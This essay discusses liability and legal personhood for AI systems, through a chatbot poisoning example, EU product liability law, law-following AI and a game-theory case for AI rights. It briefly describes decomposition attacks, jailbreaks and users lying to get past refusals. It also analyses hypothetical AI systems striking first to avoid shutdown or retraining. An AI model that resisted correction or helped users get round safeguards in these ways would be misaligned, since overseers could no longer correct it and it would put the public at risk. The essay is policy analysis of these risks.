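Suppose a registered chatbot tells a user how to make a poison, and the user kills several people with it. The victims' families find the chatbot in the register and sue it.

The European Parliament left the Commission to choose between two liability rules, and that choice determines what the families would have to prove. Under strict liability, they would have to show that they suffered damage and that the chatbot's harmful functioning caused it. Under the alternative, called risk management in the resolution, the court would look for whoever was able to minimise the risk, normally the developer. Under either rule, the families would need the record of the conversation, which the developer holds, and would have to answer the argument that the killer made his own decision and could have found the recipe in a book. Making the chatbot a legal person wouldn't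 help them obtain the record or answer that argument.

Legal personhood creates a new problem because the families must identify which legal person gave the answer. A robot is a single machine, but a provider may run thousands of copies of one model at once and replace it within months. If each version is a separate person, every new release starts with a clean record. An open-weight model run at home may not be in the register.

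If the families win, the insurer and the fund pay them up to the limit. The payment doesn't change the model, which will give the next user the same answer until somebody retrains it or adds a better classifier. A court could order those repairs, but the order would have to bind the developer, who controls the weights and the safeguards. Without such an order, the developer has a financial reason to act only if the payout costs it money, for example through a higher premium.

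Compensation also comes after the harm. It can pay for an injured survivor's treatment, but it cannot help those who died, and no fund could cover the losses from a pandemic.

### How a small fund weakens the incentive

The size of the fund affects safety as well as compensation, as an invented example shows. Suppose that each year a model has a 10 in 100,000 chance of enabling an attack that does €10 billion of harm. Better safeguards would cut the chance to 1 in 100,000. Multiplying each chance by the amount someone would have to pay gives the expected yearly cost:

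| Who pays | Expected cost with present safeguards | Expected cost with better safeguards | Developer's yearly gain from improving them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer, in full | €1,000,000 | €100,000 | €900,000 |
| The AI person, from a €10 million fund that the developer supplied | €1,000 | €100 | €900 |

If the better safeguards cost €200,000 a year, a fully liable developer saves €700,000 by adding them, while a developer that can lose only the fund ends up €199,100 worse off for doing so. The danger to the public is the same in both cases, but the fund covers only a thousandth of the possible harm, so liability gives the second developer only a thousandth of the incentive to prevent it. Real developers also care about their reputations, their regulators and the lives at stake, so they wouldn't ignore safety altogether, but liability would add almost nothing to those motives.

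The €900,000 figure assumes that the developer could pay €10 billion. A developer with €1 billion would go bankrupt first, so it would gain only €90,000. Limited liability already weakens the incentive for ordinary companies, and making the AI system a legal person with a small fund would weaken it much further.

One remedy is to insure the AI person for the full €10 billion. If the developer pays a premium that matches the risk, improving the safeguards lowers the premium from about €1 million to €100,000, which restores the developer's full incentive to improve them. But the insurer has to be able to tell the two risks apart, and an attack with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 leaves no history of claims to calculate from. The insurer could use the UK institute's jailbreak times instead, though nobody knows how to convert hours of jailbreaking into a probability of mass murder. If the insurer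 charged every developer the same premium, victims would be better protected, but a developer would save nothing by improving its safeguards.

Lawmakers could instead make the owners pay whatever the fund can't. That restores the incentive only up to the owners' wealth, so a developer would be tempted to transfer the model to a small company with few assets. To prevent this, the law would have to make the developer itself liable. The victims would then have the same claim against the developer that they could have had without an electronic person. The fund could still pay them quickly while the developer, the host and the company that built the app argued over their shares, but such a fund doesn't require the AI system to be a legal person.

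### Punishing an AI system

A company can treat damages as a business expense, but a criminal conviction also condemns what happened. Gabriel Hallevy, an Israeli law professor, argued in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010) that an AI system could be guilty of a crime. He thought courts could often blame a human instead. Someone who uses an AI system to commit a crime is guilty much as if they had used a small child, and a programmer who should have foreseen the crime may be guilty of negligence.

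But if the system itself carries out the prohibited act and has the required mental state, Hallevy saw no reason to exempt it from criminal liability. He defined knowledge loosely, as taking in and processing factual information. By that definition, a chatbot knows about a planned bombing once the user has described it, even if nobody at the company does. Hallevy also adapted the penalties, replacing the death penalty with deletion and prison with a period out of service.

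His theory works best when users are open about their purpose. If an attacker hides it, the chatbot has no more information about the plan than the company does, and such attackers probably receive many of the dangerous answers that get past a model's refusals. Hallevy would treat a chatbot deceived in this way as an innocent tool.

In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch decided against punishing AI systems under criminal law, because it would require radical legal changes and might have serious drawbacks. They preferred modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, possibly with wider civil liability. They did see a case for convicting an AI system when it causes harm that would be criminal if a human had done it, but no identifiable human is criminally responsible. A conviction could show victims that society takes the wrong seriously, and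 could deter developers and owners, who would lose a valuable system. Abbott and Sarch based this case on the punishment of companies. Courts already attribute employees' mental states to a company, and some offences don't require a mental state.

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant opposed AI personhood in *Of, for, and by the people* (2017). They accepted that a legislature can make almost anything a legal person, including an AI system. But they objected that people would use AI systems with that status to shield themselves from liability, and that a system that violated someone's rights would be very hard to hold to account.

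The International Tin Council shows how an artificial person can leave its creditors unpaid. Governments set it up to stabilise the price of tin. In 1985 it ran out of money, owing banks and metal traders hundreds of millions of pounds. Britain's House of Lords ruled in 1989 that the member governments didn't have to pay its debts, because the council was a separate legal person.

A defender of personhood can reply that it need not shield the developer, since a legislature could keep the developer fully liable alongside the AI system. Baeyaert similarly proposes giving AI a limited legal status in particular fields while humans keep ultimate liability. Other scholars would give AI systems legal duties without full personhood.

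In April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics sent the Commission an open letter against electronic persons. They thought Parliament had overestimated what robots could do, and that none of the existing types of legal person would fit. Treating a robot like a human would imply that it had human rights. Treating it like a company wouldn't work either, because a company has people who represent and direct it.

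Lawmakers could meet that last objection by appointing human guardians, as New Zealand did for the Whanganui River. But Alexander and colleagues argue that the legal person in such cases is really an organisation of people with rights and duties concerning the river, rather than the river itself. An electronic person with human managers and a fund would likewise be an organisation of people, and company law already provides for those.

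Another objection is that a machine can't feel punishment. *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (Ehrett, 2026) asks whether a robot can feel the pain, discomfort or frustration associated with legal sanctions. Companies can't feel these things either, but fines still influence them. A fine works because shareholders lose money and managers may lose their jobs, and these people can change how the company behaves. The people who can change how an AI system behaves are at its developer, which a court could fine directly.

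Deletion is different because it works even if the system feels nothing. No one can learn how to make a poison from a deleted model. However, governments can take a model out of service without a criminal trial, as the June order against Anthropic showed, and a court can't delete the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

### Legislatures reject the idea

The EU soon abandoned the idea of electronic persons. According to Ehrett, it drew a widespread backlash from technologists and didn't appear in later resolutions. In October 2020, when Parliament asked for new rules on liability for AI, it stated that AI systems didn't need legal personality.

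The Commission then proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have helped victims obtain evidence and prove that a human or a company was at fault. It formally withdrew the proposal in 2025, which therefore mainly helped defendants. Baeyaert attributes the withdrawal to industry resistance and a lack of agreement among governments, and sees it as a turn away from electronic personhood. That seems a misreading, because the directive wouldn't have made any AI system a person.

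Some American states have banned AI personhood in advance. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. In March 2026 Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill 94 to 2, and bills were pending in five other states by the end of June, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). The Idaho statute, reproduced in Idaho Pressbooks' *Idaho Legislation*, prohibits granting personhood to "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects".

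AI wasn't always the main target of these bills. A Washington legislator introduced his after voters in the city of Everett had given legal rights to a river, and it covers AI alongside weather and astronomical objects. Oklahoma's sponsor, Cody Maynard, was concerned about liability. He wanted to ensure that "companies can't shift off any accidents onto the AI" (quoted in Kiowa County Press' *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*). He gave the example of a company blaming its self-driving technology for a crash.

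Pope Leo XIV made much the same argument to AI researchers at the Vatican on 30 October 2026. He said giving AI systems rights or legal personhood "risks obscuring human responsibility" and would leave injured people "to confront a faceless entity", according to Arab News' *Pope warns AI agents are 'tools, not persons'*. He also said machines have no body, feel neither joy nor pain, and don't know from within what responsibility means.

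The pope's point about responsibility doesn't depend on his view of what machines feel. Even if an AI system had feelings, a developer could still use it to avoid blame. A large company can seem faceless too, but a court can question its managers and examine its records, as Florida's prosecutors are trying to do with OpenAI. Associated Press' *Pope says most urgent challenge facing AI race* reports that the pope also called for independent oversight, clear accountability and remedies for harm.

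The state bans don't provide those remedies. They prevent a victim from suing the AI system itself but don't make the developer liable, so the victim still has to prove negligence or a defective product. They also don't solve the problem of the small fund, because a developer can still put its model into a subsidiary with few assets. Idaho's statute expressly preserves the personhood of companies that the state already recognised. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that American company law already lets software control a company that has no human members. If Bayern is right, an AI system could get most of the practical effects of personhood without legally being a person.

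In The Regulatory Review, Tony Rost, who runs an organisation called The Harder Problem, makes a different criticism, that none of the bans expires or requires lawmakers to look at new evidence, even though some of the bills also declare that AI isn't conscious. He proposes that the bans lapse after ten years unless legislators renew them. Until then, they would still stop companies from blaming their software. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which has gone to court on behalf of chimpanzees, has challenged Utah's law, arguing that it violates the separation of powers. The case was pending in June.

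Lawmakers worried about liability could refuse to let AI systems bear it without first settling whether those systems are conscious. Companies bear liability without being conscious, so liability does not require consciousness.

### Suing the developer over a defective product

The EU has chosen to treat AI as a product and hold its manufacturer liable. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, expressly covers software, and its preamble states that AI providers count as manufacturers. It applies to products that enter the market from 9 December 2026. Models on the market before that date stay under the 1985 directive.

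An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless, which avoids the question of what the company knew. A court can order the developer to hand over evidence once the claim is plausible. If the case is still excessively difficult to prove, for instance because the technology is complex, the court must presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely, and the developer can then try to disprove it. Neither a contract nor a national law may cap the developer's liability to the victim.

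A chatbot may not count as a product, because the directive excludes pure services. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) suggests asking who is using the software. Someone who drives their own car is using a product, while a taxi passenger is buying a service. The institute concludes that a chatbot offered to consumers is a product, because people decide for themselves when to open it and what to type. The EU's Court of Justice has not yet ruled on this.

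The directive also excludes information as such. In 2021 the same court refused to apply product liability to a newspaper that had printed harmful health advice. The European Law Institute would extend this exclusion to text that an AI system displays, but not to text that it generates. A chatbot that reproduces a page from a chemistry manual might therefore be exempt, while one that pieces together a method from several sources would be covered. This distinction is sensible because much of what a chatbot offers beyond a library is the ability to combine scattered facts.

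The families in the poisoning example would then have to show that the chatbot was defective, although it gave accurate instructions and did what its user wanted. The test is whether a product provides the safety that the public is entitled to expect, and the public includes people the user might poison. A chatbot that tells anyone who asks how to make a poison would probably fail, but one that does so only after an expert has spent seven hours jailbreaking it might pass, because the law doesn't require perfect safety. If the developer has broken a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, the court presumes a defect. It isn't settled whether the AI Act's duties on systemic risk count as such rules.

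Causation is likely to be the hardest part. Under the directive, a developer is no less liable because a third party, such as the poisoner, also caused the damage. But the families must first prove that the defect was a cause. The European Law Institute notes that national law governs this question when the software prompted a human decision that led to the harm. A developer will argue that the killer would have found the recipe anyway. Courts may therefore have to estimate uplift for one person, which is harder than measuring it in an experimental trial.

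These obstacles reduce the incentive but don't eliminate it. If victims of the €10 billion attack could prove their case only one time in ten, a developer able to pay in full would still gain €90,000 a year from better safeguards, a hundred times as much as with the €10 million fund. The gain would be smaller if much of the harm fell outside the directive, which lets individuals claim for death, injury, and damage to private property and data. A hospital shut down by a cyberattack couldn't claim for its lost income, though a patient injured as a result might be able to claim.

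If the developer goes bankrupt, a European Union directive lets member states pay victims from a compensation scheme, preferably without using public money. Such a scheme resembles the fund the European Parliament suggested in 2017, but it doesn't require making the AI system a legal person. Member states don't have to set one up, and the directive doesn't require developers to buy insurance.

The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so a researcher who posts a model online as a hobby owes victims nothing under it. A company that releases open weights as part of its business may still be liable. Anyone who substantially modifies a model, for example by removing its safeguards, and then puts it on the market counts as its manufacturer. An attacker who modifies a model for private use does not count as its manufacturer, but he may be the only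 person the victims can sue.

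## Giving AI systems legal duties of their own

An AI system could have legal duties even if it has no money and suing it would achieve little. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposed that the law impose duties directly on AI systems and require the people who build them to make them comply. Such a system would refuse an illegal order from its user, much as a soldier must refuse some illegal orders from a commander.

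### Duties without rights

The proposal concerns AI agents, which don't only write answers but also carry out tasks on a computer, such as sending emails or running code. O'Keefe and colleagues have in mind future agents that match a human expert at any computer task. They distinguish two kinds of loyal agent. A law-following AI serves its principal, the person it works for, within the law. An "AI henchman" breaks the law whenever this helps its principal and the risk of getting caught is low enough. Some customers may prefer henchmen, so the market won't necessarily produce law-following agents.

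An AI agent would become what O'Keefe and colleagues call a "legal actor". The law would treat the agent's actions as its own and impose duties on it, but wouldn't give it rights, whereas a legal person has both. Babies have rights and almost no duties, but duties without rights are much rarer. The precedent O'Keefe and colleagues identify is slavery, which they reject as a model for anything. They leave open whether AI systems might one day deserve protection, and accept that people may be tempted to grant rights to systems they depend on.

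Sceptics object that an AI system is a tool, and that nobody imposes duties on a knife. Proponents of such duties reply that if a knife could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. Current models can read a statute and reason about whether an action would break it, so programmers don't have to translate the law into code first.

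### What the system knew

O'Keefe and colleagues concentrate on agents because an agent can break many more laws than a system that only writes text. They don't work through the case of weapon instructions, but their idea easily applies to it. The obvious starting point is 842(p), the American ban on teaching weapon-making to someone the teacher knows is planning a violent crime. Congress would have to extend the ban to AI systems, because the law's definition of a person doesn't include software.

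A court would then have to decide what a machine knows. Many people doubt that AI systems have mental states at all. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that courts can't look inside human minds either, and infer knowledge and intent from the circumstances. They think the law should choose whichever method of inference best protects society, even if nobody can settle what the system really thinks. They suggest several kinds of evidence, which a court could weigh together:

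| Evidence | What it could show in a weapons case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Text the system received | The user described an attack before asking for help | No use if the user hid the plan |
| Facts that appear often in the training data | The system had the information that a substance is a poison | No bearing on what this user wants |
| Instructions from the developer and the user | Someone told the system to help with an attack, or to refuse | A jailbreak can disguise an instruction |
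| The system's written reasoning | It noted signs of an attack and answered anyway | The written reasoning may not match how it reached the answer |
| Measurements of its internal workings | It had registered the danger of the answer | Researchers are still developing the methods |

The first kind of evidence would change the result in the earlier example, where a user tells a chatbot that he wants to blow up a federal building. The company escaped liability under 842(p) because no employee had read his message before the chatbot answered. But the chatbot had received the message, so under this rule it knew his intent and broke its duty by answering. Hallevy's definition of knowledge gives the same result, though he wanted courts to be able to convict the machine, whereas O'Keefe and colleagues mainly want a standard that developers must build their systems to meet.

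Intent is easier to infer from a series of actions than from a single answer. An agent that keeps trying to talk a vulnerable person into transferring money is plainly trying to get the money, and most people would describe it that way. The same goes for an agent that tries one exploit after another until it gets into a hospital's network.

At a 2025 workshop in Cambridge, legal scholars and computer scientists voted on whether a mental state is something a subject experiences or whatever best explains its behaviour. They were evenly split on humans, but most preferred the second view for AI systems, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026). O'Keefe works at the institute, so the participants may have been more open to his approach than lawyers in general.

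Lawmakers could also drop the mental element. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest a separate list of offences for AI agents, perhaps marked with an asterisk to distinguish them from the human versions. An agent would commit "deceptive business practice*" if it made the false statement and a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected the harm.

### When the user lies

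Suppose a man who plans to poison a colleague tells a chatbot that he is writing a novel. If the duty depends on knowing the user's intent, the chatbot can explain the poison without breaching it. The same is true when a user gives no reason for asking, as most users don't. A chatbot that refused only what 842(p) forbids would therefore answer more weapon questions than ChatGPT or Claude, which are supposed to refuse detailed instructions even when the user offers an innocent explanation. O'Keefe and colleagues don't want the law to be the only limit on AI systems, so a developer could keep its stricter refusals. It would then be relying on those refusals, rather than the legal duty, to stop users who lie.

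The asterisked kind of offence works better against a clumsy lie. A novelist needs a convincing scene, but doesn't need exact doses or a supplier who asks no questions, so a reasonable person would become suspicious as a supposed novelist moved from discussing the plot to asking for them.

The reasonable person standard is little help with a single well-disguised question. In the hypothetical service described earlier, 100 of 10 million daily requests were harmful, or one in 100,000. A reasonable person who received one of those requests wouldn't expect that user to attack anyone, but a reasonable person who answered all 10 million would expect some of the users to. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that an action that is harmless when a human does it can be harmful at the speed or scale of an AI system. Lawmakers would need a new rule for AI systems, such as a ban on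 giving certain details to any unverified user. They would then have to define those details, and American courts might treat the rule as a restriction on speech.

A decomposition attack, in which a user splits a question across several accounts, defeats both versions because no single conversation reveals the plan. A court could combine the conversations, as some courts combine the knowledge of different employees. But a chatbot that can't see its other conversations can't obey a duty that depends on them.

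### Testing the system and punishing people

Because fines and punishment may mean nothing to an AI agent, O'Keefe and colleagues rely on the agent's design to make it obey the law. They borrow the idea from the law professor Lawrence Lessig, who pointed out that a speed bump slows drivers without anyone having to catch them. They also cite corporate law, under which American states grant charters only for lawful purposes and can dissolve a company that keeps breaking the law. A director who deliberately makes a company break the law violates a duty to the company itself.

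The penalties would fall on people and companies. The law could regulate anyone who develops, possesses, deploys or uses an AI agent. For example, a developer might have to take reasonable care that its agents follow the law, and a user might be liable for knowingly running one that doesn't. Courts could award punitive damages against a reckless developer, and regulators could impose fines even if nobody was hurt.

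O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that penalties after the fact would be enough. Illegal behaviour by an agent may be hard to detect, its effects may be hard to prove, and the company responsible may be unable to pay. For high-stakes uses, they would require agents to reach a minimum score on a test before deployment. They favour this most strongly for government, where officials often have immunity from lawsuits. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) likewise argues for verifying that agents will obey the law, even when told not to, before giving them government power.

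The proposal leaves open whether private companies should need approval for their AI agents, because compulsory approval could hold back innovation and restrict personal freedom. A milder rule would make developers disclose which laws their agents follow and how reliably. The chatbots that people ask about poisons are private products, so the approval requirement may never apply to them.

One of the more speculative ideas, which might cover open-weight models, is to build chips that block any agent an approved body hasn't certified. To stop an attacker who fine-tunes a certified model at home, the chip would have to detect that the weights had changed, and nearly every chip able to run such models would need the same safeguard.

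### A built-in control with a legal standard

This proposal still relies on the developer's training and testing to prevent dangerous answers. Even the sample rules in *Law-Following AI* all address people who develop, possess, deploy or use agents. O'Keefe and colleagues accept most of this. They present law-following as a form of alignment, the effort to make AI systems keep to limits that humans set, and note that Anthropic and OpenAI already instruct their models to avoid illegal activity.

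In their view, the law improves on a company's own rules because elected legislators write it and courts settle disputes over its meaning, while a small group of employees writes a company's rules and can change them. They also argue that without legal duties for AI agents, an employer could replace a worker who has to obey the law with a machine that has no such duty.

A more technical reason for putting the duty on the AI system is that an American employer is automatically liable for an employee's wrong only if the employee has committed one. If an AI agent can't commit a wrong, the rule can't apply to it. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) gives the example of a founder who has a team of AI agents run a company without supervision, and notes that it would be difficult to hold the founder liable. It adds that the agents' behaviour will either comply with the law or violate it, whatever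 their legal status.

Lawmakers can compare an AI system's conduct to a human's without creating a new legal status. A 2025 bill in Rhode Island would make developers of certain models strictly liable for some injuries if the model did something that would be a crime, an intentional wrong or negligence if an adult human did it. The bill imposes no duty on the model itself. For dangerous knowledge, this seems better than giving AI systems their own duties, because it is clear who has to pay.

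### Objections to law-following AI

Several people at the Cambridge workshop worried that calling an AI system a legal actor would draw attention away from its developer. O'Keefe and colleagues had anticipated this objection and answered that developers would have their own duty to make the system law-following. The worry is also weaker for legal duties than for electronic personhood, since nobody is proposing that the AI system pay in the developer's place.

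Others thought the proposal didn't go far enough, because a fair trial of an AI system might require giving it a lawyer and a right of appeal. The Institute for Law & AI concedes that this seems correct, but thinks an AI agent could manage with far fewer rights than most legal persons. In practice, a developer whose own liability depended on the finding would probably pay to contest it.

Hernandez Delgado, in *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), makes a more damaging criticism. Unlike ordinary code, a trained model's behaviour can't be reduced to fixed rules, so designing AI systems to follow the law may achieve less than promised. Safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests, for example, work on most prompts but not all. O'Keefe and colleagues don't propose to hard-code the law, and they admit that making AI systems reliably obey it is an unsolved problem. Tests can still measure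 how often a system fails, but the UK institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. A standard that allowed no failures would therefore ban all of those systems, and any other standard would have to specify how many failures are acceptable.

Training a system to obey more strictly could also make it refuse more harmless requests. O'Keefe and colleagues cite OpenAI's tests of GPT-4.5, an early 2025 model, which refused 85% to 99% of forbidden requests but answered only 71% to 85% of permitted ones. The workshop report also describes a risk of discrimination. Men commit more violent crime than women, and a system that learned this in training might refuse to tell a man what it would tell a woman.

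### Giving AI systems something to lose

If developers can't make AI systems obey, the law could try giving the systems a reason to cooperate. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes letting AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue people who wrong them. The proposal is for future systems that have their own goals, can plan strategically and are roughly as capable as humans.

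They argue that a company that discovers such a system pursuing the wrong goals will, by default, shut it down or retrain it. The system would then fail to achieve its goals, so it has a reason to act first. Threatening it with punishment does little to deter it, because it already expects the worst outcome for its goals. They model this as a game in which each side either attacks the other or leaves it alone. Shutting down or retraining the system counts as an attack by the humans.

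| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans leave AI alone** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If the AI system leaves humans alone, humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by not attacking. If it attacks, humans get 1,000 by attacking and nothing otherwise. Humans therefore do better by attacking in both cases, and so does the AI system. Both end up with 1,000 when they could have had 3,000, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. This result depends only on the order of the payoffs, which mainly assumes that the winner gets the loser's resources and that striking first is an advantage.

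A treaty wouldn't solve the problem, because nobody would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. Salib and Goldstein also reject a simple right not to be shut down. Humans couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AI systems grew more capable, and any benefit to the AI system would come at humans' expense. But trade benefits both sides. Humans might supply computing power in return for a cancer cure, and thousands of such deals would make peace far more valuable. The AI system needs contract rights to rely on the deals, property rights to keep what it earns, and the right to sue to protect both.

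Suppose, using an invented figure, that future trade is worth 4,000 to each side. Peace is then worth 7,000, more than the 5,000 from a surprise attack. But a side that expects to be attacked still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by waiting. Trade can therefore preserve a peace that both sides already trust, but it can't create that trust. Starting with small deals might help, since neither side loses much if the other cheats.

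The most obvious objection is that an AI system could spend its earnings on becoming more dangerous. Salib and Goldstein think the incentive to keep trading would usually outweigh this. They add that fines and other penalties could deter a system that owns property, but not one with nothing to lose, so they think rights have to come before duties.

Another objection is that humans will soon have nothing to sell to AI systems. Proponents reply that even a system that is better at everything may pay humans to do less valuable tasks so that it can spend its time on more valuable ones. The argument fails for a system powerful enough to defeat humanity without risk to itself.

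This has little to do with a user who asks for a poison recipe, and Salib and Goldstein say that misuse isn't their main subject. A chatbot that answers such a user isn't protecting interests of its own, so a share in future trade gives it no reason to refuse. Contract rights might even lead AI systems to charge for weapons training, as Arthur did. Courts won't enforce a contract to commit a crime, but a sale paid for in advance can go ahead without them. Fines could deter a system that valued its money, though a user could still deceive it by lying about his purpose.

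The two problems overlap when someone deliberately gives a harmful goal to an agent that can plan far ahead. An agent told to cripple a power grid might resist shutdown to finish the task, and the game would then apply. But trade would be a poor way to pacify it, because extra computing power would help it carry out the attack.

### Fictional personhood and legal identity

In a summary for the Institute for Law & AI, Salib and Goldstein point out that companies and nation-states already have the rights they propose. Alexander and colleagues call a company's legal status fictional personhood, meaning that the law creates it. The alternative is legal identity, the status of a human being. Under the United Nations' definition, legal identity normally begins with registration at birth and ends with a death certificate. Legal identity automatically brings basic rights, including life, due process,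 free speech and freedom from slavery.

The choice strongly affects accountability. Fictional personhood would work like the European Parliament's electronic persons. Victims might therefore depend on a small fund for compensation, but the developer could still own and retrain the model.

If an AI system had legal identity, it would be the defendant, and it would be much harder to correct. Freedom from slavery would presumably prevent a company from owning it, and a right to life might prevent the company from deleting it. Today, a developer that finds its model explaining nerve agents can retrain it at once. If the model had legal rights, the developer might first need its consent or a court order. The model could also claim free speech for its answers, which would undercut Salib's argument that they don't come from a speaker with rights. The developer might also escape liability, as parents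 usually do for the crimes of an adult child.

Alexander and colleagues take legal identity for AI systems seriously because they want to keep the law free of contradictions and arbitrary exceptions. They think courts may manage today's liability cases while treating AI systems as objects. They expect more trouble if people want to marry their companion robots or leave them an inheritance, which nobody can do with an object.

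Their account also poses a problem for law-following AI, because a legal actor with duties but no rights is neither a person nor an object. O'Keefe and colleagues would answer that the law can separate rights from duties, as it does for babies, who have rights but no duties, though babies are still persons.

Legal identity also requires that there be an individual to register. If each running copy of a chatbot were a person, closing a conversation might count as a death. Alexander and colleagues would consider personhood only for advanced systems that are distinct enough to count as individuals, which probably rules out the chatbots people now ask about weapons.
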